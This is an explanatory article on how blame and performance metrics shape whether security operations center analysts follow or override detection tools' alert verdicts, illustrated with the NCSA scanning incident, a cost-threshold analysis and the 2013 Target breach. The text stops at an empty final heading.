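# Blame and accountability when security analysts follow or override automated alert verdicts

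## How an alert is closed or escalated, and what each mistake costs

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks. Detection software sends the team alerts about activity that may be an attack. An analyst can close an alert, usually by recording it as harmless, or escalate it by passing it to more senior staff, management or an outside body as possibly real. A closed alert may turn out to have been a real intrusion, and an escalated one may have had no attack behind it. Organizations then ask who was at fault. Those who might be blamed include the analyst, the manager who set the analyst's targets, the supplier of the tool and the executives who decided staffing levels. The answer matters beyond fairness, because analysts see who takes the blame and may treat the next alert differently.

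Detection tools also give a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain on what they flag. An analyst follows the verdict by deciding in line with it and overrides it by deciding against it. Some tools match network traffic against fixed rules, while others use machine learning to spot unusual behavior. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a SOC where an AI companion drafts the verdict for the analyst.

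### From the detection tool to the ticket

At 03:44 on November 10, 2021, a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility at the University of Illinois, tried to reach 250 outside machines within five seconds, and Zeek, an open-source network monitoring tool, raised an alert. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the episode from the center's records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The alert came from a fixed rule that used no machine learning and could not establish whether an intruder had taken over the server and begun looking for further victims or a colleague had started a web crawler. The researchers found that 384 of the center's internal addresses had set off scanning alerts. Some belonged to crawlers or to legitimate scanners that other units had set up without properly telling the SOC.

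In a larger SOC, an alert like this one first reaches a security information and event management system (SIEM), software that collects alerts and logs from many sources and combines related ones. It then goes to a tier 1 analyst. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of the field, describes tier 1 staff as often junior. They filter out false alarms and send the rest to tier 2. Tier 2 analysts investigate in depth and, according to *SAIBERSOC* (2020), work out how to contain the attack and recover from it. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and look for intruders on their own initiative. The division seems stable, since *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes much the same three tiers.

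Much of tier 1's work is looking for an innocent explanation for an alert. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs about how they do this. The interviewees ask whether the activity is still going on, which programs were running on the server, and whether anyone has changed the network lately. They also need to know the business. One analyst's team had been misled when a customer's network went silent on Fridays because nobody there worked that day.

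Analysts have limited power to act on the answer. According to *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a study of a conversational assistant for security staff, tier 1 analysts typically have little or no authority to act against a suspected attack, so they open a case and escalate it. Where a company has outsourced its monitoring, even the provider may lack that authority. A lead analyst at one such firm told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers but could not shut down any communications. Every later response still depends on the tier 1 analyst's decision whether to escalate, even though that analyst has the least power to stop an attack.

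The decision to close or escalate an alert leaves a record, but how full that record is depends on which the analyst chose. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that organizations consider opening tickets automatically for certain types of alert. Its predecessor, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), listed what a ticket should contain: the current status, a summary, the indicators of attack, related incidents, every handler's actions, a list of the evidence, the handlers' comments and the next steps. NIST told handlers to log facts, not opinions, to timestamp each step from detection to resolution, and to date and sign every document.

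Those duties begin once the team suspects an incident. An alert that tier 1 closes as harmless never triggers them, so the decision most likely to look bad a year later can have the least documentation, perhaps little more than a name, a time and the word "benign". Blame depends on the name. NIST makes an organization's leadership responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk, but leaders don't close tickets, so the name on the record is the analyst's.

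An alert can also stay open without anyone deciding whether to close or escalate it. Analysts hand over their open alerts at the end of a shift, with ticket numbers and the names of whoever is working on them, and a night shift usually has fewer people to take them. At NCSA, the attack had set off 1,101 alerts by the time an analyst recognized it and cut the server off at 07:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert.

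### Errors of following and errors of overriding

Leaving aside uncertain verdicts and alerts that nobody answers, eight combinations of verdict, decision and truth are possible. Half of them are mistakes.

| Tool's verdict | Analyst's decision | Truth | Result | Where the error comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Escalate | Attack | Attack passed on | No error |
| Malicious | Escalate | No attack | False escalation | Following |
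| Malicious | Close | Attack | Missed attack | Overriding |
| Malicious | Close | No attack | False alarm closed | No error |
| Benign | Escalate | Attack | Attack passed on | No error |
| Benign | Escalate | No attack | False escalation | Overriding |
| Benign | Close | Attack | Missed attack | Following |
| Benign | Close | No attack | Harmless activity closed | No error |

Requiring analysts always to follow the tool would prevent mistaken overrides, but it would leave the organization with every error the tool makes and remove the reason for employing analysts. After a missed attack, an analyst who closed the alert on a benign verdict can point to the tool, but if the verdict was malicious, the file shows the warning and the name of the analyst who overrode it.

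Older tools rarely give a benign verdict. A rule either fires or doesn't, and a fired rule amounts to a verdict of "malicious", or at least "suspicious". Closing an alert therefore always overrides the tool, and analysts do this all day because most alerts have no attack behind them. Analysts have a real choice between following and overriding only when a tool sorts its own alerts into harmful and harmless. Language models that triage alerts do this, and their designers have to decide how freely the model may call something harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) instructs its model to give a confident "false positive" only when there is positive evidence of an innocent explanation, or when the alert contains nothing anomalous and has no plausible link to an attacker. If the alert contains the fingerprint of an attack tool but the surrounding evidence is sparse,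 the model should prefer "true positive", which implies that missing an attack is worse than escalating a harmless alert.

Analysts have to close or escalate an alert without knowing for certain whether it is a real attack. A false escalation comes to light when tier 2 investigates and finds nothing, often the same day. A missed attack comes to light only if someone later discovers the intrusion and traces it back to the ticket. Analysts therefore get steady feedback about false escalations but very little about missed attacks.

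### What real queues contain

The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* is an impression rather than a count. It comes from a lead analyst at a British monitoring provider, who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues also surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. One participant reported one actual threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. The researchers recruited through senior contacts, mostly at security firms and mostly in Europe, and only two of the 20 survey participants used tools based on machine learning. The study is good evidence of how analysts think about rule-based alerts, but it gives only weak support for any estimate of how many are false.

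Interviewees in Alahmadi and colleagues' study distinguished false alarms, where the tool fired without a security event, from benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected a condition that had a legitimate business reason. For example, a tool may correctly flag outdated versions of Java as vulnerable, but many companies run them anyway. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% false-positive figure consisted mostly of benign triggers. An analyst who closes a benign trigger isn't necessarily overriding the tool, since the analyst can accept everything it reported and still be right to close the alert.

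Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million Zeek alerts from NCSA, covering April 2018 to July 2022 with a gap in late 2020, and investigated the causes of the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022. Benign triggers caused 48.91% of these, and failed attack attempts caused 27.37%. Successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%. The researchers could not determine the cause of the other 23.72%, even with help from two NCSA analysts.

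NCSA runs an open network that researchers all over the world log in to, which makes it different from a typical company, and the dataset leaves out alerts from individual computers. Even so, after an automatic blocking system dealt with 44.9% of the alerts in the later period, about 13,764 a day were left for a SOC of nine people. If all nine worked every day and did nothing else, each would have one alert every 19 seconds of an eight-hour shift. Nobody investigates alerts that fast, so the analysts must be handling much of the queue in bulk, whatever the procedures require.

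The 0.01% is also easy to misread because it counts alerts rather than attacks. Three successful attacks set off alerts in that period, and the server that began scanning in November 2021 produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. A second attack produced 12. The third, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. Going back to 2018, four of the center's eleven successful attacks set off no relevant network alert, so analysts had none to close or escalate.

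Other queues contain a much higher share of real attacks, depending on how much filtering comes first. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company and passes suspicious sessions to human reviewers. The reviewers labeled 34% as true positives, 17% as true but not malicious and 49% as false. Many of the false ones were complex but harmless sessions that the system had passed on as a precaution. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) repeats one SOC's report that its share of true positives rose from 7.07% to 33% after it began scoring and grouping alerts by risk. The chance that an alert is real can therefore differ several thousandfold between queues, which bears directly on whether an analyst's decision to close it was reasonable.

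### The escalation threshold

A missed attack and a wasted investigation seldom cost the same, which is why *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats triage as a cost-sensitive decision. A little algebra shows where the line falls. Let p be the probability that the alert marks a real attack, given what the analyst knows at the time. Let M be the cost of a missed attack and F the cost of a false escalation, and count correct decisions as free. On average:

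- closing costs p × M;
- escalating costs (1 − p) × F.

Escalating is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the analyst should escalate when

**p > F / (F + M)**

This is the escalation threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters: doubling both leaves it where it was.

In an invented example, a false escalation costs an organization $200 in staff time and a missed attack costs it $199,800. Escalating is then worthwhile once the probability of a real attack reaches 200 / 200,000, or 0.1%. The organization should accept up to 999 false escalations to catch one real attack, because 999 false escalations cost the same $199,800 as one missed attack.

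The formula assumes, too generously, that tier 2 recognizes every real attack that reaches it. *SIR-Bench* (2026) puts the detection rate of tier 2 analysts at 85–90%, but the figure deserves little weight because it is based on unspecified "SOC operational data". If tier 2 catches 85% of the attacks, escalation saves 0.85 × M instead of M, which raises the threshold only from 0.1% to about 0.12%.

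The share of real threats in the queue matters far more. At NCSA the average alert had a roughly 0.008% probability of belonging to a successful attack, well below this invented threshold, so escalating every alert unexamined would waste money. An alert there is worth escalating only if something about it raises that probability about thirteenfold. For the survey participant who found one threat in 100 alerts, the average probability was 1%, ten times the threshold. That participant's organization should want every alert escalated unless the analyst finds a benign explanation.

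Even an analyst who applies the threshold perfectly will miss attacks. If an analyst closes 10,000 alerts, each with a 0.05% chance of being real, every closure is correct by the 0.1% rule, but on average five of them will be attacks. It is outcome bias to condemn those five closures because of how they turned out, rather than judge them by what the analyst knew at the time.

NCSA records show that about a month before the break-in of November 2021, the same attacker scanned at least 175 of the center's machines, including the one later broken into, on five different days and set off five alerts. At the time, these were five scans on a network where the automatic system blocked about 3.8 million scanning alerts in under two years. Knowing about the break-in makes it tempting to read them as warnings.

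### When the analyst's costs are not the organization's

Analysts stand to lose time, reputation and job security from a mistake, rather than bearing the organization's losses, so their threshold for escalating an alert can be very different from the one that would suit the organization.

Some SOCs assess analysts against a closure target, a requirement to finish a certain number of tickets, as Alahmadi and colleagues note, citing earlier research. For an analyst under such a target, each false escalation uses up time and may bring a complaint from tier 2. A missed attack may never surface, or may surface months later with nobody asking who closed the ticket. If the harm to the analyst is given invented values of 1 for a false escalation and 4 for a missed attack, the escalation threshold becomes 1 / 5, or 20%, which is 200 times higher than the organization's. It is then sensible for the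 analyst to close an alert with a one-in-ten chance of being real. The analyst also has little reason to look closely, since few alerts would reach 20% however long the analyst looked. The likely result is reflexive dismissal, which means closing alerts as harmless without the investigation they call for.

Now suppose the analyst has seen a colleague dismissed over a missed attack. A false escalation still costs 1, but a missed attack costs 9,999 (again an invented figure). The threshold falls to 0.01%, a tenth of the organization's, and at NCSA almost any oddity would push an alert above it. This is defensive escalation, which means escalating mainly to protect oneself from blame rather than because the evidence calls for it.

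Some analysts do seem to escalate out of fear. An engineer at a monitoring provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are "afraid not to raise" alarms to the customer and raise a lot of them to be on the safe side, though this is one person's account of other people's motives. The researchers add that analysts fear fines, but the interviewee they quote on fines was talking about outages. A fine for an outage penalizes disruption, so if anything it makes a false escalation more expensive.

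So far the penalty for a missed attack has been the same whatever the tool's verdict, but it can differ. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that the analyst's penalty is 1 for any false escalation, 4 for missing an attack after following a benign verdict, and 99 for missing one after overriding a malicious verdict. The probability of a real attack stays at 5% throughout.

If the automated verdict is benign and the alert has a 5% chance of being malicious, the analyst's expected cost is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for closing it and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for escalating it. The threshold for escalating is 20%, so the analyst closes the alert. If the verdict is malicious, the expected cost of closing rises to 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, while the cost of escalating is still 0.95. The threshold is now 1%, so the same analyst escalates the alert on the same evidence. The organization's threshold is 0.1%, so it would want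 the alert escalated both times.

In practice a verdict is evidence, and a good tool's verdict should change the analyst's estimate of p. Holding p fixed isolates the effect of blame, which makes analysts more likely to follow the verdict even when it carries no information. A manager who saw that analysts nearly always agreed with the software could not tell from the agreement alone whether they trusted its verdicts or were avoiding blame.

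All this assumes that overriding a verdict attracts more blame than following it. That is plausible, since the overridden warning stays on record. But an employer might instead judge an analyst more harshly for accepting a benign verdict without checking it, because checking was the whole job. Experiments have to test whether people blame the two analysts differently, and by how much, because arithmetic cannot settle it.

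F also changes with workload. According to *SherAgent* (2026), analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert, and the SOC it describes has hundreds a day that need manual work. At 15 minutes each, 300 such alerts take 75 hours, or more than nine full shifts. While tier 2 has people free, a false escalation wastes a quarter of an hour. Once the queue is full, it also delays the alerts behind it, which may include a real attack. If that raises the organization's F tenfold in the invented example, from 200 to 2,000, its threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and it should close an alert at 0.5% that it should have escalated when the queue was short. An analyst who fears dismissal still weighs the two mistakes at 1 and 9,999, and so keeps escalating at 0.01%, which further delays the alerts that matter.

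## Measuring analysts by the tickets they close

In April 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned organizations against judging a SOC by its tickets. He argued that analysts who are measured on how fast they close tickets will dismiss alerts as false positives when they ought to investigate them. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* (2026) reports that he objected to organizations applying their IT service desk measures to SOCs. A closed service desk ticket usually means that an employee's laptop works again, and the employee will come back if it doesn't, but an analyst who wrongly closes an alert won't hear about the mistake from the attacker.

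Risky Bulletin's *UK NCSC blasts SOC metrics* lists four measures that Chismon criticized: tickets processed, time taken to close a ticket, detection rules written and volume of logs collected. He wrote that the NCSC had seen promising SOCs "rendered entirely ineffective" by badly chosen metrics. This is an official's testimony rather than a measurement, though his agency has reason to know.

He also described analysts who call themselves "ticket monkeys". Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports that their employers measure them on how quickly they click "false positive" and then shame them for missing real attacks. If a manager expects 100 closures in an eight-hour shift, analysts have 4.8 minutes for each alert, whereas *SherAgent* put the work on one high-severity alert at 10 to 20 minutes. Whoever set the target has in effect decided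 that analysts will skimp on many alerts, but the closed ticket has the analyst's name on it and probably no mention of the target.

Measures of this kind are common. In a 2025 survey of more than 900 security leaders by the market research company IDC, 34.9% of teams were measured by incidents handled and 23.4% by alerts. Security vendors sponsored the survey. The figures are for teams, so they don't show how many managers rank individual analysts this way.

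### Meeting the target without catching more attacks

Each closed ticket adds one to an analyst's count, whether it took twenty seconds or twenty minutes. An analyst who wants a higher count can start with familiar-looking alerts, close each with a word or two, and leave the ambiguous ones for someone else. In *Mismatched SOCs*, a study of a university's SOC, Gwavava and Morin (2025) describe similar tactics: picking easy tickets, hurrying the review and writing quick, incomplete notes. They point out that an experienced analyst who takes the most complex alerts may close few tickets and look slow.

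Another defect of average time to close is that finding an attack can make it worse. In an invented example, an analyst receives 100 alerts, one of them real. The analyst closes 90 after two minutes each and investigates the other ten for 15 minutes each, for an average of 3.3 minutes. The real attack was among the 90 and is now recorded as harmless. If the analyst had recognized it and the incident had taken ten hours to resolve, the average would have been about 9.3 minutes. A SOC can reduce this effect by stopping the tier 1 clock when the analyst escalates, but a two-minute dismissal still produces a lower average than a careful handover.

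Palo Alto Networks' *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?* similarly criticizes mean time to resolution. The measure suits a network operations center, where the job is to keep systems running, but in a SOC it encourages analysts to rush to close incidents instead of investigating them fully, which would teach the organization something about preventing the next attack. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so this is a vendor's opinion, although it agrees with the NCSC's.

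Counting alerts handled adds another problem, because the count depends heavily on how noisy the tools are. At NCSA, the Illinois research center, the hijacked server triggered 1,101 alerts before an analyst cut it off. If someone had acted on the first alert, the center would have had a better outcome but recorded only one alert handled instead of 1,101.

Rewarding analysts for the number of detection rules they write distorts the other measures. The easiest way to write many rules is to write loose ones, which fire on harmless activity. Analysts close the extra alerts quickly because most are obviously false, so the figures for alerts handled, tickets closed and time to close all improve. Measuring log volume can mislead in a similar way. According to Help Net Security, an organization that collects logs for their quantity can get a false sense of coverage and may keep the useful ones for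 less time.

### What the NCSC would measure instead

Chismon would tell senior management only whether the SOC detects and responds to attacks in good time, which is usually measured by time to detect and time to respond. Real intrusions should be rare in a well-defended organization, so he recommends creating test cases. In red teaming, hired testers attack the organization covertly, as a real intruder would. In purple teaming, the testers work openly with the defenders, so they spend less effort on each attack and can try more ways in. Chismon thinks purple teaming is often better value for a SOC.

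ITWeb's *Addressing the 57% blind spot* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Kaspersky in which organizations assessed their SOCs mainly by mean time to respond and mean time to detect, while false-positive rates and cost per incident were secondary. The article promotes demand for SOC consulting, which Kaspersky offers. But if organizations already favor the measures Chismon recommends in the NCSC's advice, it isn't obvious why so many analysts would feel pressed to close tickets.

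Part of the answer may be that people use similar names for different measures of time. MTTR can stand for mean time to respond, to resolution or to remediation. Gwavava and Morin measure it from when an analyst opens a ticket to when the analyst closes it, so quickly dismissing a real attack improves the average. In a red-team exercise, the testers know when the attack began, so the organization can measure from that point, and a quick dismissal counts as a failure to detect.

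*The perfect SOC* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that in red-team tests by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one SOC closed a real alert as a false positive, while another contained the intrusion within 20 minutes. A manager looking only at closure times could have mistaken the false-positive closure for good work.

Chismon suggests measuring the analysts themselves by their knowledge. Managers could track how complete the team's documentation of attackers is, which threat reports analysts have read and acted on, what training they have finished, and how well they get on with the IT administrators. He also wants managers to watch job satisfaction and the share of relevant systems that send the right logs. Analysts should have time for hypothesis-led hunting, in which they think of a plausible attack and search the logs for evidence of it. Most hunts find no attacker,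 but the analysts learn the technique and can propose new alerts.

Some of these measures, like a ticket count, can be met with little real work. An analyst can skim a threat report and mark it as read. One analyst interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) complained that the industry already preferred certifications to competence, and that skilled people without certifications could not get jobs. Chismon also advises SOCs to set hard limits on the false-positive rate when they decide whether to adopt a detection rule. A manager in Kokulu and colleagues' study described the danger of this, saying that he could eliminate every false positive if asked, but would then miss some real attacks.

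Chismon would let SOC managers keep counting tickets, since they may need the numbers to see how the week is going. But he would keep the counts from anyone outside the SOC, and arguably from the analysts as well, in case the numbers lead to the wrong behavior. This is difficult because analysts can see their own queue, and a manager who watches closure counts every week may let them influence a performance review without ever announcing a target.

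### What the research has measured

Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 SOC employees at 46 companies and interviewed the 18 who agreed, ten managers and eight analysts, for about 45 minutes each. The interviewees worked in six sectors, including airlines, education and finance, and 13 of them worked for an in-house SOC. Two researchers coded the transcripts, and the team compared the share of analysts and managers who raised each problem.

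Evaluation metrics produced one of the widest gaps between analysts and managers. Half of the analysts who discussed them called them inefficient, compared with 10% of managers. Slow response showed the opposite pattern, with 50% of managers and 20% of analysts seeing a problem. These percentages are imprecise because at most ten managers and eight analysts answered, so the 10% has to be one manager and the 20% one analyst. Some participants also recruited others from their own organization, and any manager who chose an analyst for the study may have passed over the unhappiest ones.

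The managers interviewed used mostly quantitative measures, such as tickets per analyst, tickets resolved and mean time to closure. They all used some qualitative measures too, but mentioned only the severity of incidents and of vulnerabilities. One analyst called the number of events useless because people ignore how many were false positives, and suspected that it was used to make the SOC look as if it was improving. Managers also had doubts, and one said that "numbers do not necessarily tell you anything." Kokulu and colleagues advise managers to explain their metrics to analysts and justify using them. The researchers did not check whether analysts under closure targets missed more attacks.

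Gwavava and Morin came closer to testing the metrics, in a much smaller setting. They studied a student-run university SOC with eleven part-time tier 1 analysts and two full-time tier 2 analysts, one of whom managed it. They interviewed the manager and the university's chief information security officer for about an hour each, then drew up nine expectations of a good analyst, such as work ethic, curiosity, collaboration and technical proficiency. The manager then rated every student on each expectation from −2 to 2.

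The researchers also ranked the students on four performance indicators taken from the SOC's software: time to close, tickets closed, tickets weighted by severity, and time spent on false positives. They added up the four ranks, so the lowest total was best. The table shows the results beside the manager's ratings, with ties marked "=".

| Analyst | Overall rank on the indicators | Rank for speed of closing | Overall rank in the manager's ratings | Manager's rating for technical proficiency |
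|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2= | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| F | 2= | 3 | 8= | −1 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| K | 5 | 1 | 8= | −1 |
| G | 6 | 2 | 10= | 1 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 10= | −2 |
| C | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| I | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| J | 11 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Only analyst H held the same place in both overall rankings. The three fastest closers, K, G and F, were all among the manager's bottom four, while C, the slowest, came third in the manager's ratings. Across all eleven students, the rank correlation between the two rankings is about −0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. With so few people, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction, so this result does not show that fast analysts are generally worse.

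Gwavava and Morin conclude that the indicators capture technical proficiency but overlook qualities such as collaboration and willingness to learn. Their table barely supports the claim about proficiency. The manager rated F and K below zero for technical skill although both were in the top half on the indicators, and gave B and J positive ratings although they came last. The manager may have misjudged the students' skills, or the indicators may not capture proficiency either. The study doesn't show which, because one person supplied all the ratings and nobody tested the students on attacks with known answers.

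The study also doesn't show that the students changed their behavior to improve their scores. K closed tickets fastest but ranked eighth for tickets closed and ninth for severity, and the researchers suggest that K may have been choosing easy tickets. D closed the most tickets and handled the most severe ones but ranked eighth for speed, perhaps because severe alerts take longer. Both explanations are plausible, but Gwavava and Morin leave how analysts perceive the indicators to future research. Without knowing that, it is hard to say whether any of the students were trying to score well on them.

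They begin their explanation of why SOCs rely on such indicators with burnout, alert fatigue and the difficulty of showing the rest of the organization what a SOC is worth, citing *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), a fieldwork study by Sundaramurthy and colleagues, among other work. Managers can easily present a chart of closed tickets to a board, but they have little to show when a SOC stops an attack early. The 2015 study concerns burnout, so it helps explain why managers want such a chart but does not measure how many attacks analysts miss because of it.

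In a Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Performance of a Security Operations Centre (SOC) Analyst*, Agyepong (2023) argues that existing measures overlook key parts of the analyst's work and proposes a weighted assessment of the different functions analysts perform. This would credit work that closure counts leave out, though someone still has to choose the weights.

### Rewarding only the escalations that prove real

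A manager who distrusts speed as a measure might instead rank analysts by accuracy, using the share of their escalations that turn out to be real attacks. An account from Texas A&M describes the opposite distortion, in which this ranking penalizes careful investigation. An analyst who looks closely at ambiguous alerts will find more that can't safely be dismissed and will escalate more of them, though most will prove to be false alarms.

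Suppose one analyst escalates only three obvious alerts, all of them real, and scores 100%. A colleague with an identical queue escalates the same three and 17 doubtful ones, of which one is real. The colleague scores four out of 20, or 20%, and ranks last despite catching an attack whose alert the top-ranked analyst closed. At the invented costs used earlier for the escalation threshold, the colleague's 16 false escalations cost $3,200, while the additional attack would have cost $199,800. The accuracy ranking therefore encourages the same error as a closure target, because under both, analysts are safest closing doubtful alerts.

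Measuring accuracy can distort the work in a different way if managers judge closures as well as escalations. CyberCX's *Measurements that matter*, based on a talk by Stuart McKay, who manages a SOC of about 30 analysts in Australia, warns that targets for triage time encourage minimal investigation and that targets for accuracy alone encourage investigations that go on too long. An analyst with no time limit can keep checking one alert while others wait. McKay's remedy is to rotate the measures at random, which makes it harder for analysts to work toward any one of them. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* recommends pairing each metric with a related one because it considers a single metric useless on its own. Both remedies come from firms in the security business, and neither is accompanied by a trial showing that analysts miss fewer attacks under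 it.

### The managers' case for speed

Managers want to measure speed because a late response gives an intruder time to spread. One participant told Kokulu and colleagues about a well-crafted phishing email that compromised the machine of a researcher's secretary. The attackers used the machine to break into the mail server, where they could watch the defenders' response, and then moved further through the network. A perfectly documented investigation of the secretary's machine would have been of limited use if it had finished after the attackers reached the server.

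Another manager in the study timed responses by priority. The team had 30 minutes to mitigate the most urgent attacks, and 1, 2, 24 and 48 hours for the four lower levels. It met these limits 87% of the time, but the manager was still dissatisfied and wanted more automation. Limits like these put less pressure on analysts handling ordinary alerts than a single average does, because the least urgent work can take up to two days. If analysts set the priorities themselves, the limits also give them a reason to assign a low priority to anything awkward.

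A time limit can also protect analysts from blame. Capita, a British outsourcing company, had a one-hour target. With a limit like that, an investigator can see that an alert waited too long even if no analyst ever made a decision about it. If most alerts wait too long, staffing and volume are the more likely causes. The manager of one outsourced SOC in Kokulu and colleagues' study rated its speed at four out of five and said it would be a five if the team were fully staffed. An analyst at another said that no matter how fast the SOC was, the final response was up to the customer. It would be unfair to hold that analyst responsible for the total response time, but a record of each stage would show where the delay occurred.

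Quick triage can also make sense when the SOC cannot investigate everything. In a hypothetical queue of 240 alerts, 1% are real attacks, and one analyst has eight hours to work through them. At 15 minutes an alert, the analyst gets through 32, picked at random. If careful work catches 90% of the attacks among them, the analyst finds 0.29 attacks on average. At two minutes an alert, the analyst gets through all 240. Even if a quick look catches only 30% of attacks, the analyst finds 0.72 on average, about two and a half times as many.

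In this example, quick triage is better as long as it catches more than 12% of the attacks. A manager who pushes for speed may therefore be right, but closure figures can't show this, because they would be the same whether quick triage caught 30% of attacks or 3%. To find out, the manager has to put known attacks into the queue and count how many the analysts wrongly close.

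## Real alerts set aside: Target in 2013 and 3CX in 2023

On November 30, 2013, detection software at the US retailer Target correctly warned that intruders were installing malicious software on the company's network. Target's security staff did not act immediately, and the intruders stole 40 million payment card records and 70 million other customer records. In March 2023, several security products began blocking a desktop phone application made by the software company 3CX. Attackers had hidden malicious code in the application, but 3CX treated the warnings as false positives for a week.

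In both cases, the tools were right and people overrode them. As far as public accounts show, machine learning did not produce the Target alert, but at least one of the products that blocked the 3CX application used it.

### Twelve days at Target

Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye earlier in 2013. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, which first reported the story in March 2014, a monitoring team in Bangalore followed the system's verdict and escalated its alerts to the SOC at Target's headquarters in Minneapolis. The SOC did not escalate them further.

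Nearly everything known about these alerts comes from that one article, which quoted mostly unnamed sources, as the Minneapolis Star Tribune pointed out. Thirteen days later, the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff published a detailed timeline in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The staff worked from press reports and expert analyses and relied on Businessweek for the FireEye alerts, so their report doesn't independently confirm the article. Target itself confirmed the essential point, admitting that its software had detected potentially malicious activity and that its staff had decided against immediate action, according to the Reuters journalists Finkle and Heavey in *Target declined to act on early alert of cyber breach*.

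| Date in 2013 | Attack and alerts | Known response at Target |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Attackers enter the network | None |
| November 15–28 | Attackers put card-stealing software on a few checkout terminals | None |
| About November 28 | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behavior on a server | None |
| November 30 | Most terminals are now infected. Attackers install software on the same server to move the stolen data out, and FireEye raises alerts | Bangalore notifies Minneapolis, which takes no immediate action |
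| December 2–3 | Attackers update that software twice, FireEye raises more alerts, and card data starts leaving the network | None |
| December 12 | The US Justice Department warns Target of suspicious card activity | Target starts investigating |
| December 15 | Attackers lose their foothold | Target has removed most of the malicious software |
| December 19 | The journalist Brian Krebs has reported the theft the day before | Target announces it |

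Twelve days passed between the alerts and the Justice Department's warning, and the first two mattered most. The stolen card numbers were on Target's machines until December 2, when, according to the security company Seculert, the attackers began sending them out. The committee's staff concluded that acting on the alerts could have stopped the attackers from sending out the numbers.

### What the Minneapolis team had to go on

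Target's spokeswoman, Molly Snyder, said that a small amount of the intruders' activity had reached the security team, which evaluated it, acted on it and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up." It is unclear what action the team took, because Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, had already told Congress that the company began investigating only on December 12.

Her statement describes a judgment, but Alahmadi and colleagues, who open their study of false positives with this case, write that the Minneapolis team ignored the alarm. The difference matters for blame, because weighing an alert and getting it wrong is a different fault from closing it after a glance. The public accounts include no ticket, notes or testimony from anyone in the Minneapolis SOC, so they can't show which of these happened, or even whether anyone closed the alert.

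FireEye's alert labeled the file "malware.binary", a generic term that gives an analyst no idea what the software does or who is behind it. The committee's staff accepted that the team could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system was raising alarms frequently. Nobody has published figures for how often it raised them. Snyder told the Associated Press, in *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014), that Target logs a "vast number of technical events" each week, but these are not FireEye alerts, and most would never have reached an analyst.

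FireEye's system at the time worked mainly by running suspicious files on an isolated virtual computer and watching what they did. This is why it could catch software nobody had seen before, and why it had no more specific name for it. The alerts also gave the addresses of the outside servers to which the thieves planned to send the data. An analyst who skimmed only the alert names would have missed these addresses, but could have opened the alert and checked whether Target had any business with those servers.

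The team also had an alert from Symantec's software, which had detected malicious behavior on the same server about two days earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that one generic alert in 1,000 is real, and that a second product flags the same server in half of real attacks but in only 1% of false alarms. The second detection then multiplies the odds of an attack by 50, raising the probability from 0.1% to about 4.8%. At the invented costs used earlier, that is 48 times the organization's escalation threshold. Only an analyst who sees both alerts together can reason this way, and it isn't known whether anyone at Target saw them that way.

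The further FireEye alerts on December 2 and 3 deserve less weight than their number suggests, because a tool that is wrong about a file once will probably be wrong about a slightly altered version of it. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on a site that tracks data breaches, reports that intruders at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff dismissed as false positives. Once a team has decided that an alarm is false, it tends to see repeats of that alarm as false too.

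The evidence against Target's SOC is that it had a correct alert, the destination addresses and a second product's detection, and apparently did not investigate for twelve days. Its best defense would be that its queue was full of identical alerts that had all proved false, which only Target's own records could establish. A director at the antivirus company McAfee called the malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated". Its sophistication has little bearing on whether the SOC was negligent, because the detection system had caught the software that moved the data out.

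### The switched-off deletion feature

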